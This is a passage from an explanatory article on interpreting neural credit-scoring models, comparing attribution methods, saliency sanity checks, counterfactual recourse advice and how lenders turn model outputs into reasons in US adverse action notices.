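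Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values here, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. With a reference of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. They call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four new characterizations that single the method out within a class of attribution methods.

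Yes/no features cause another problem, because integrated gradients depends on how the network scores applicants who can't exist, such as someone with half a delinquency. Suppose the network had learned 4H²U instead of 4HU. Every real applicant's score would stay the same, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. But integrated gradients would give the history about 2.67 and the card use about 1.33, and the history would rank above the inquiries. The Shapley values would stay at 2 each, because they use only the actual yes/no combinations.

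Changing the reference shifts credit between the history and the card use, just as it does for Shapley values. The usual reference for photographs is a black image, but black pixels then always get zero credit, even if the classifier recognizes a cat by its black fur. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) described the choice of reference as "an open research question".

### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

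Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the output score backward through the network instead of slopes. It divides the score among the units that fed into the output, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs.

In the loan network, the interaction unit passes 4 points back. It received 1 from H, 1 from U and −1 from its fixed offset, for a total of 1. Under the basic LRP rule, H gets 4, U gets 4, and the offset gets −4. An explanation that lists only the features therefore adds up to 13.5, like the gradient. Another common rule passes points back only to inputs that contributed positively, so H and U get 2 each. LRP has many such rules, and a user has to pick one for each type of layer.

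*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a related method, DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference back through the network. The loan unit's total rises from −1 for the reference applicant to 1 for the denied one, while its output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule divides the change in output by the change in the total, which gives ½, and multiplying by 4 gives H and U 2 points each. The contributions always add up to the change in the score, and computing them takes only one backward pass. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), averaging DeepLIFT over several references, a method called DeepSHAP, gives approximate Shapley values.

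| Method | H | U | D | Q | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| LRP, basic rule | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

The main objection to LRP and DeepLIFT is that two networks with identical outputs can get different explanations, though an applicant has no reason to care how the developers arranged the arithmetic. Suppose x is the number of late payments and y the number of loans repaid. One network computes max(0, x − 1 − y), and another computes max(0, max(0, x − 1) − y). The two networks always agree when x and y are zero or more. For someone with three late payments and one repaid loan, both return 1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives the late payments 1.5 and the repaid loan −0.5 in the first network, but 2 and −1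 in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar pair of networks to argue for integrated gradients, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks here.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Each filter in a layer produces a map of where it responded. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to whole parts of objects. It calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to each map and averages it over all positions to get one weight per map. Then it adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a heat map of the regions that counted in favor of the class.

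The heat map is coarse because the last layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. It also leaves out evidence against the class. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the heat map by the output of guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each unit on the way back. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports user studies in which the explanations helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. The method is of little use to the mortgage applicant because the entries in a credit file have no positions to highlight.

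### Capital One's test on a credit-risk network

Modarres, Louie and colleagues, at the bank Capital One and Columbia University, tried these methods on credit data in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018). They used a public dataset of applications for home-equity credit lines from FICO, the credit-scoring company. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 17 and 5 units, to predict 90-day delinquency, and it was right on 73% of the applications held out from training. A logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of delinquency, had the same accuracy.

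They used the regression's weights as the correct answer and compared each method's most important features with the regression's top seven. Integrated gradients matched all seven, DeepLIFT six and LIME only two. However, LIME's explanations had the smallest distance from the regression's weights.

These results don't show which method explained the network best. The regression is a different model, and the network may have reached the same accuracy in a different way. If the network had learned an interaction like the one between history and card use, a faithful explanation could have scored lower because it included that interaction. The regression's weights are also global, while the explanations concerned individual applicants. Modarres and colleagues ask whether the disagreements came from interactions the network had learned or from errors in the explanations.

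Their second experiment, on the choice of reference, is more informative because it doesn't require a correct answer. They explained the same applicants against many different references. With random references, the choice of reference could affect an explanation as much as the applicant's profile did. The explanations varied less when all the references were borderline cases, which the network gave a 50% risk, and less still when they used only the ten borderline cases most similar to the applicant.

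No reference was an obvious choice. The network gave the average applicant, a seemingly natural reference, a 59% risk. It gave an applicant with no credit history a risk of about 100%. Against that second reference, the numbers for anyone with a lower risk would add up to less than zero. The explanation would then mostly cover why they are safer than a newcomer, but they want to know why they were denied. A borderline applicant avoids this problem, but the researchers found that such a profile has no particular meaning in lending.

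### What happens when the network has learned nothing

A saliency map that outlines a bird is a plausible explanation for the label "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others trained. The networks included Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

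In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If it produces the same maps as one trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing how images relate to their labels.

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass |
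| Guided backpropagation | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Mixed |

Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, no matter how many layers had random weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the maps' values changed almost immediately. Both methods multiply the slopes by the input, or by its difference from the reference, so the shape of the image shows through whatever the slopes are. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people can't judge these methods by looking at the maps.

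### Objections to the randomization test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already replied to an earlier workshop paper by the same team. In *A Note about*, they traced the apparent failure of their method to how the team had compared the maps. The comparison ignored signs. It also included black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical handwritten digit image and receive zero attribution from any network when the reference is black. After they removed these pixels, the rank correlation between the original and randomized maps fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, which is what multiplying the image by random numbers would produce. When they kept the signs, it fell to 0. They did not argue that this made integrated gradients trustworthy. The later *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports correlations both with and without signs.

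Another objection is that a map from an untrained network can look right by accident when the image contains only one thing to highlight, such as a digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this problem. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. With both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, maps from the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps from an untrained network highlighted both photographs. They suspect that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

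In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that a map of random dots would get an almost perfect score on the randomization test, because it never resembles the previous map. They also showed that replacing only the upper layers can leave much of a network's behavior intact, in which case a faithful map shouldn't change completely. When they covered the highlighted parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and LRP predicted the effect on the output better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did, which nearly reverses the ranking from the randomization test. Blurred patches create unnatural images, so this measure isn't perfect either. They recommend using randomization only to check whether a map changes at all.

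*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the test in two ways. One version averages out noise before comparing maps, and the other randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. The second version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient. Every method's map changed at least somewhat, so none failed outright, but all the methods scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, random numbers outranked established methods by small margins.

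Researchers still use the test but expect less of it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites its shortcomings. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers picked at random instead of starting from the top. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative. This seems right. The objections undermine the original ranking of methods, but they don't justify an explanation that stays the same whatever the network has learned.

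The problem extends beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper warns that many ways of interpreting networks, including feature attribution, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and a test against specific alternatives. For example, a lender could test whether "recent delinquency" ranks first more often for the trained network than for networks with random weights.

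## Counterfactual explanations and advice on what to change

Counterfactual explanations show a rejected applicant what would have led to approval, which feature attributions don't. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them for automated decisions in general in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year learns that the lender would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. They argued that such explanations help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without describing the model's inner workings. The EU's Court of Justice has since mentioned that one way to explain a credit decision is to show how different data would have affected the result.

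### Searching for the nearest approved application

Training a network means keeping the data fixed and adjusting the weights. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the application until the network gives it the desired score. Many altered applications would reach that score, so they look for the one closest to the original:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

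Here x is the real application, x′ the altered one, f the model, y′ the target score and d a measure of distance. The multiplier λ determines how heavily a missed target counts compared with a large change. On a network, the search works like this:

1. Fill in x′ with random values and choose a small λ.
2. Use backpropagation to find how the whole expression depends on each entry, and move every entry a little in the direction that lowers it.
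3. Once the entries settle, check the score. If it is still too far from the target, raise λ and continue.
4. Repeat from other random starting values, because the search can get stuck, and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

The search for a counterfactual often fails on neural networks. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods, using up to 50 rejected cases per test. On a loan-default dataset, Wachter and colleagues' method found a valid counterfactual for every applicant when the model was linear, but for only 70% when it was a small neural network.

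The loan model has just 16 possible applications, so one can simply score the alternatives:

| Change to the application | New score | Decision | Can the applicant do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the card use (U) | 5.5 | Approved | Yes, with enough money |
| Lengthen the credit history (H) | 5.5 | Approved | Only by waiting |
| Remove the delinquency (D) | 6.5 | Denied | Only if the entry is wrong |
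| Remove the inquiries (Q) | 7 | Denied | Only if the entry is wrong |
| Remove both D and Q | 4 | Approved | Only if both entries are wrong |

The last column does not account for old entries that may eventually drop out of the file. Every approved version of this application includes at least one of the three approved changes in the table.

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) points out that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model, because they report its actual output for another input. LIME's formula, by contrast, is an approximation. But a true counterfactual can leave out a lot. An applicant who reads only about card use doesn't learn that the delinquency added 3 to the score. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that, while a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision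 depended on it, the decision may still have depended on race when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

### What counts as near

Years of credit history and pounds of income have no common unit, so the distance measure needs an exchange rate. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

where MAD(k), the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for feature k and the middle value. A change in a feature that varies widely across the data therefore costs less. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

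In the loan model, the nearest solution depends on how distance is measured. Suppose again that each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, and that the target score is exactly 6. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest solution lowers either the card use or the short-history entry by 0.875 and changes nothing else. If distance is the sum of the squared changes, one large change adds more distance than several small ones with the same total. The nearest solution then lowers the short-history entry and the card use by about 0.29 each, the delinquency by 0.30 and the inquiries by 0.25. No applicant could make these changes exactly, because a recent delinquency is either present or absent.

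Wachter and colleagues ran into both problems with data on law students. Their network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and they searched for changes that would have produced an average prediction. With plain squared distances, one student's grade-point average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. The search also returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. They fixed the impossible race values by trying each permitted value separately. With the weighted absolute distance, the same student's grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9. For the Black students in their examples, the search also changed race to white, which revealed the network's bias.

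### Several answers instead of one

The nearest change may be useless to a particular person. Someone without savings can't pay down a card, however near that change is. Mothilal and colleagues therefore search for several counterfactuals at once, with a method called DiCE. It minimizes

average loss + λ₁ · average distance from the applicant − λ₂ · diversity

The loss is low when the model's output is safely on the approved side of the cutoff. Unlike the squared difference between the output and a target score, it doesn't push the search towards extreme scores. The diversity of two counterfactuals is 1 − 1/(1 + δ)², where δ is the distance between them. For larger sets, diversity is the determinant of a matrix built from all the pairwise distances.

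In the loan model, let δ be the share of the four features on which two answers differ. Two identical answers have a diversity of 0. Pairing "lower the card use" with "lengthen the history" gives 0.56, with "remove the delinquency and the inquiries" 0.67, and with a change to all three other features 0.75. The last pair scores highest even though lengthening the history alone would be enough for approval, so rewarding diversity can produce needlessly demanding advice. The distance term counteracts this, and an optional last step restores numerical features to their original values where the loan would still be approved.

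Nearly all of the counterfactuals DiCE generated on four datasets were valid. For LendingClub loans, its sets of ten were up to eleven times as diverse as those from simpler methods, measured on the numerical features, but they were further from the original applications. Mothilal and colleagues also trained a very simple classifier on at most ten counterfactuals per case, as a stand-in for a person guessing how the model behaves nearby. It did about as well as LIME, which used 5,000 samples.

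Some of the counterfactuals were absurd as advice. One changed an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a predicted income below $50,000 into a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. DiCE lets users rule out such changes by fixing features or limiting their values.

### Changes that a person can make

An applicant may find it very difficult to become younger but can cancel credit cards, as Górski notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026). Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build this difference into the search:

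minimize cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a list of changes, and A(x) contains only the actions available to this person. Age cannot be changed, the number of credit cards must be a whole number, and a person can earn a PhD but not lose one. Integer programming software, which solves optimization problems with whole-number choices, then finds the permitted action that takes the least effort. To list alternatives, the procedure rules out the combination of features it has just found and solves the problem again. Ustun and colleagues call this list a "flipset" and suggest including it in denial letters.

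If no permitted action works, the software proves that none does, in less than a tenth of a second in their experiments. A gradient search can't do this, because failing to find an answer doesn't mean there is none. Suppose the lender in the loan model tightened its cutoff from 6 to 5. Paying down the card would still bring the score to 5.5, but the lender would now deny the application. If the delinquency and inquiries are correct, nothing else would help, so the applicant would have no recourse even though anyone can read the model's formula.

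Ustun and colleagues found that routine modeling choices can take recourse away. They trained several logistic regressions on 30,000 credit card customers, varying a penalty that makes the model use fewer features. Everyone had recourse when the penalty was small, but some people had none when it was large, even though accuracy hardly changed. The median person with recourse had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles under a small penalty and by 39 under a large one. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted. Replacing it with one recording whether they had *recently* defaulted would let people recover.

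In another experiment, the training data excluded everyone under 35. The median shift required of young adults rose from 14 percentiles to 66, although the lender still approved the same share of applications.

The proofs apply only to linear models, so they don't cover neural networks or the loan model, which includes an interaction. Ustun and colleagues suggest approximating a network near the applicant with a linear formula, as LIME does. That may find useful changes, but it can't prove that none exist.

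### Realistic combinations and side effects

Even if each change is possible on its own, the altered application may not resemble any real person's. Recourse researchers call realistic inputs "plausible", a different sense from the plausibility of an explanation. Keeping an application realistic often requires changing more features. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on the loan-default network, a method called CFVAE, which learns to generate typical-looking applications, produced the ones closest to real applications but changed about 12 of the 20 features. CoGS changed 1.3 on average and still succeeded for 98% of applicants, but its altered applications were about ten times as far from the nearest real ones as CFVAE's.

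A change to one feature can also alter others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000 when salary is added to five times savings, which is short of the required $225,000. An ordinary counterfactual would suggest a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings. The total is then $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so the applicant doesn't need the full $25,000 raise.

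Karimi and colleagues search over actions an applicant could take instead of over finished applications. They use a causal model, a set of equations that describes which features affect which, to work out how an action would change every other feature, and then check what the lender would decide. This also allows for features that people can't change directly but can influence, such as a credit score, which may rise after someone saves more.

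For 50 rejected people in a German credit dataset, the actions suggested by earlier methods took on average 39% more effort than those suggested by Karimi and colleagues' causal method with a logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. The earlier approach would have had one 32-year-old man wait six years, whereas with the causal model he could apply the following year for $800 less. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because Karimi and colleagues prove that their actions can never take more effort than the earlier ones if the causal model is correct. They also measured effort with that same model, which they had estimated with simple regressions. The experiment therefore shows how much effort applicants could save, but doesn't establish that real applicants would save that much.

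Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and explain. They also argue that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. I think their simpler method is right for that purpose, because correcting a wrong card-use entry doesn't change anyone's salary or savings.

### Four hidden assumptions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that such advice depends on four easily overlooked assumptions.

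The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action in real life. "Increase your income" could mean finding a better-paid job or waiting for a raise. If the model also uses length of employment, a new job resets it to zero and may lead to another denial. Waiting increases both features, so a smaller raise may be enough. If the letter never mentions length of employment, the applicant can't know that changing jobs is a bad idea.

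The second is that the training data can show how changes in different features compare. An extra year on the job might equal an extra $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither figure measures how hard the changes would be for that person.

The third assumption is that only the loan matters. Staying in a job to build a longer employment record is poor advice for someone who needs the health insurance that another job offers. A higher income has benefits beyond the loan, so it may be the better goal even if reaching the model's cutoff that way takes a larger change.

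Finally, the advice assumes that the model stays the same, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that the only possible outcomes are yes and no. A model might favor people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who stays longer than advised could end up worse off. In the loan model, card use is either high or not, so an applicant who pays off most of a balance but stays above the threshold still scores 9.5. An approval may also come with an interest rate that the applicant would not accept.

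Some of these problems would be smaller if lenders knew more about applicants' lives, but Barocas and colleagues object that collecting that much information would reduce applicants' autonomy. They also stress how much power lenders gain by choosing which explanation to give. In the loan model, "your credit history is too short" and "your card use is too high" are equally valid counterfactuals, but an applicant would need years to fix the first and might fix the second by next month. Showing every option would solve this, but it would gradually reveal the model, which many lenders want to keep secret.

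### When the lender retrains the model

Paying down a card takes months, and lenders regularly retrain their models on new data, so the advice may no longer work by the time an applicant has followed it. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) tested this in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They trained a model, generated advice for everyone it rejected, and trained a new model of the same type on different data. They then counted how many of the applications, once changed as advised, the new model rejected.

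The failure rates ranged from 0 to 100%. On bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, 97% of Ustun and colleagues' recommendations and 98% of Wachter and colleagues' failed with logistic regression, even though the old and new models were both about 95% accurate. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, fewer than 1% failed. On German credit data, where the second dataset was a corrected version of the first, the failure rates were 8% and 4% with logistic regression but 35% and 37% with random forests. Advice based on a causal model failed 96% of the time with random forests on the same data.

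So no method or type of model was reliably safe. But the results don't provide a typical failure rate for lenders. One comparison was between schoolchildren in Jordan and Kuwait, with fewer than 130 pupils in each dataset, and a bank's customers rarely change that much between two versions of a model.

Advice tends to fail because the search looks for the cheapest change, which usually ends up just past the cutoff. Rawal and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, cheaper advice is more likely to fail. For a linear model whose boundary shifts by a distance δ against the applicants, they derive a failure probability of

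1 − exp(−ρδ)

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the recommended applications clear the old boundary. If the boundary moves by exactly that average distance, 63% of the advice fails.

In the loan model, paying down the card clears the cutoff by only 0.5. If retraining raised the weight of a delinquency from 3 to 3.6, an applicant who followed all of the letter's advice would score 6.1 and be denied again. Removing the delinquency and the inquiries clears the cutoff by 2 and would still work, but the applicant can't choose that option.

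Advice can also fail without any change in the data, because equally accurate models may lead to different advice. Suppose that in the lender's records, everyone with a short history also has high card use. A second model that adds 4 for a short history, regardless of card use, would then give every past applicant the same score as the first, so no accuracy test on those records could distinguish the two. But after the applicant pays down the card, the first model gives 5.5 and the second still gives 9.5.

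### Advice designed to survive a new model

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which it describes as the first attempt at advice that withstands such changes. Robust methods of this type consider a range of possible future models and look for the easiest change for the applicant that would lead to approval even under the least favorable one.

The result depends on how wide the range is. Suppose every weight in the loan model could rise by 0.3. After paying down the card, the applicant could then score 3.3 + 2.8 = 6.1, so robust advice would have to ask for more. If the weights could rise by only 0.3 in total, the worst case would be 5.8, and paying down the card would be enough. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) notes that robust advice can require much larger changes from applicants. It therefore studies models whose weights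 can change only by a limited total amount, as in the second case, and gives an algorithm that provably finds the robust advice requiring the smallest change for linear and closely related models. Other work, cited in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025), aims for probabilistic guarantees that a counterfactual will remain valid if the model changes.

Ahmed and colleagues tested seven robust methods on a neural network, using the German credit data and its corrected version. The last column of the table comes from their separate tests on the loan-default dataset, which has 20 features.

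| Method | Valid at first | Valid after retraining | Features changed, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LARR | 100% | 100% | 10.5 |
| RBR | 100% | 76% | 20 |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% | 1 |
| TReX | 100% | 70% | 14.6 |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% | 20 |
| APAS | 92% | 42% | 6 |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% | 9 |

Even with methods designed to be robust, a quarter or more of the advice usually failed. LARR is the exception, but before any retraining it succeeded for only 78% of applicants on the loan-default network, and for nobody on a network trained on data about criminal defendants. RBR and ROAR changed every feature. If that count is right, they changed even the applicant's sex and age group, which the benchmark treats as unchangeable. The comparison includes no ordinary method, so it doesn't show how much the robust ones helped. It also tests only a change in the data, not disagreement between equally accurate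 models, which is the problem TReX addresses.

A lender could avoid these problems by honoring the advice it gave. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan whatever the current model's output. That would protect applicants better than any of the seven methods, but the lender would bear the risk that the old model was wrong.

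### Passing the model and repaying the loan

The size of that risk depends on whether following the advice makes people more likely to repay. Suppose, as before, that the reference applicant's log-odds of default are −8. Paying down the card then lowers the denied applicant's predicted probability of default from 82% to about 8%. But the model has learned only that people with low card use default less often, not what happens when someone lowers their card use to get a loan. If the applicant spends less and pays off the balance, their risk of default may well fall. But if they pay it off with money borrowed from a relative, they owe as much as before, even though the card balance disappears from the file.

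Some advice would flip the decision by making the applicant's record worse. For a 28-year-old, Ustun and colleagues' software listed changes that included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, and using slightly more of the available credit. No loan officer would recommend either change, and both reflect quirks in the fitted model.

Ustun and colleagues distinguish between features that are causally related to creditworthiness, such as income, and features that are easy to manipulate, such as social media presence. They suggest that a lender compare the least effort applicants need to get approved when they can change only the first group with the least effort they need when they can also change the second. If applicants need much less effort in the second case, the model rewards manipulation. Karimi and colleagues' causal equations can't distinguish the two kinds of feature,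 because they describe how features affect each other and the lender's decision, not how they affect repayment.

Advice that improves an applicant's file but not their ability to repay can harm applicants too. Someone who gets a loan this way may default. If many people follow such advice, low card use will stop predicting repayment and the lender will retrain its model, which may invalidate the advice for the next applicant.

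## How a model's output becomes the reasons in a denial letter

US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the reasons for the rejection, but not to tell them what would get them approved. Lenders state the reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice, which lists a few short items such as "number of recent inquiries". To get from a model's score to that list, a lender has to divide the score among the features, group related features, rank the groups, decide how many to name and choose the wording. Each step can change which reasons the applicant reads.

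### What US law requires

Congress introduced the requirement in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the Senate report on the amendments, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the requirement was meant to discourage discrimination by making creditors explain their decisions, and to help rejected applicants learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". The report's examples of useful reasons are a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and already over-extended finances.

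The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a creditor has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A denial must come with specific reasons or with a statement that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score or meet the creditor's internal standards isn't specific enough.

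An official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, contains the rules that matter most for models:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- A creditor can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The example is "age of automobile".
- A creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence".
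- There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

If a person reviews the application after the model has scored it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

The interpretation also gives two acceptable ways to select reasons. The creditor can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results substantially similar to either of these. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each entry. In the loan model, however, the 4 points for a short history combined with high card use don't belong to either feature alone.

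In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB said that creditors owe applicants accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. It withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. As Shanklin and colleagues note, the withdrawal didn't affect the statute or the official interpretation, so the obligation remains.

In April 2026 the CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the new rule took effect on July 21. It removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be illegal because of its impact on a protected group, and narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. It kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the notices are meant mainly to deter this kind of discrimination.

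States can add their own requirements. Colorado's law on automated decisions, which covers lending, is due to take effect in January 2027. The version passed in 2024, which legislators have since amended, required companies to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, let people correct wrong data and offer them an appeal.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure that they developed at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. It works as follows:

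1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Subtract the reference applicant's log-odds of default from the denied applicant's.
3. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments.
4. Divide the difference among the groups using Shapley values, always switching a whole group at once.
5. Give the groups with the largest contributions as the reasons.

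They call the method Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, because it uses a single reference profile. For a model that includes the product b·x₁·x₂, the first feature's contribution from that term is

½ · b · (x₁ᴰ − x₁ᴬ) · (x₂ᴰ + x₂ᴬ)

where D marks the denied applicant and A the approved one. In the loan model, b is 4 and both brackets equal 1, so the short history gets 2, as before.

Nair and colleagues consider the calculation practical for up to about 20 features and recommend grouping features when there are more. They reject LIME for this purpose because the approved applicant may be very different from the denied one. A linear formula that fits well around the denied applicant may be badly wrong for the approved one.

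They demonstrate the procedure on simulated data about 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features for each. They constrain their neural network to be monotone in six of the features, so more late payments, for example, can never lower the predicted risk. They argue that every credit model should meet this kind of constraint, because otherwise the reasons may make no sense. The constraint didn't reduce accuracy here. On new data, the constrained network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for an unconstrained one.

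One denied applicant had a predicted default risk of 85.8%. When Nair and colleagues treated the features separately, the largest contributions came from the number of accounts 30 days past due (31%), the amount past due (29%), the age of the applicant's oldest credit (27%) and the number of accounts 60 days past due (17%). A letter with two reasons would have listed the same problem twice and left out the credit age. After they grouped related features, the past-due accounts contributed 76% and the credit age 30%, and other groups made small negative contributions.

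Grouping also avoids scoring impossible applications, such as one with several overdue accounts but no amount overdue.

But the choice of groups also affects the ranking. If the lender in the loan model put credit history and card use into one group, the group would get all 4 points and rank first, even though neither feature ranks in the top two on its own.

A broad group is also harder to name precisely. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out that a large contribution from "revolving credit" doesn't show whether the problem is high card use, a high balance or a low limit. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) An appendix to Regulation B, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warns against approximate labels. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references",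 not "insufficient credit references".

### Upstart's procedure and the choice of words

The lending company Upstart groups features later in the process. According to its *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, Upstart calculates a SHAP value for every feature, adds up the values within predefined groups, and ranks the groups by how much they counted against the applicant. One group might combine several measures of credit inquiries, such as the number in the last six months and the total on file.

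Sudjianto and Burakov note that the Shapley value of a group of features generally isn't the sum of the features' individual Shapley values. Suppose three features add 6 points to the score, but only when all three are present, so each gets 2. If two of them belong to the same group, Upstart's approach adds their values, giving the group 4 and the remaining feature 2. The Wells Fargo procedure switches the group as a unit, so the group and the remaining feature get 3 each. The two lenders could therefore rank the same factors differently, even with the same model and reference.

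Upstart then checks the direction of each reason. High balances usually count against applicants, but in a complex model, low balances may be the risk factor for a particular person. A "D-score" measures how well the applicant's values fit a statement such as "balances too high", and the software picks a different statement if they don't fit. This goes beyond the legal minimum, under which the letter could list only "balances".

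Denial letters word missing data differently from unfavorable data. If an applicant declines to disclose their savings and the model counts this against them, the letter cites a "lack of information regarding current savings and investments". Citing only the savings would suggest that they were too low. Cases like this may be common. Consumer Compliance Outlook cites a CFPB estimate that 26 million American adults have no record at the three national credit bureaus.

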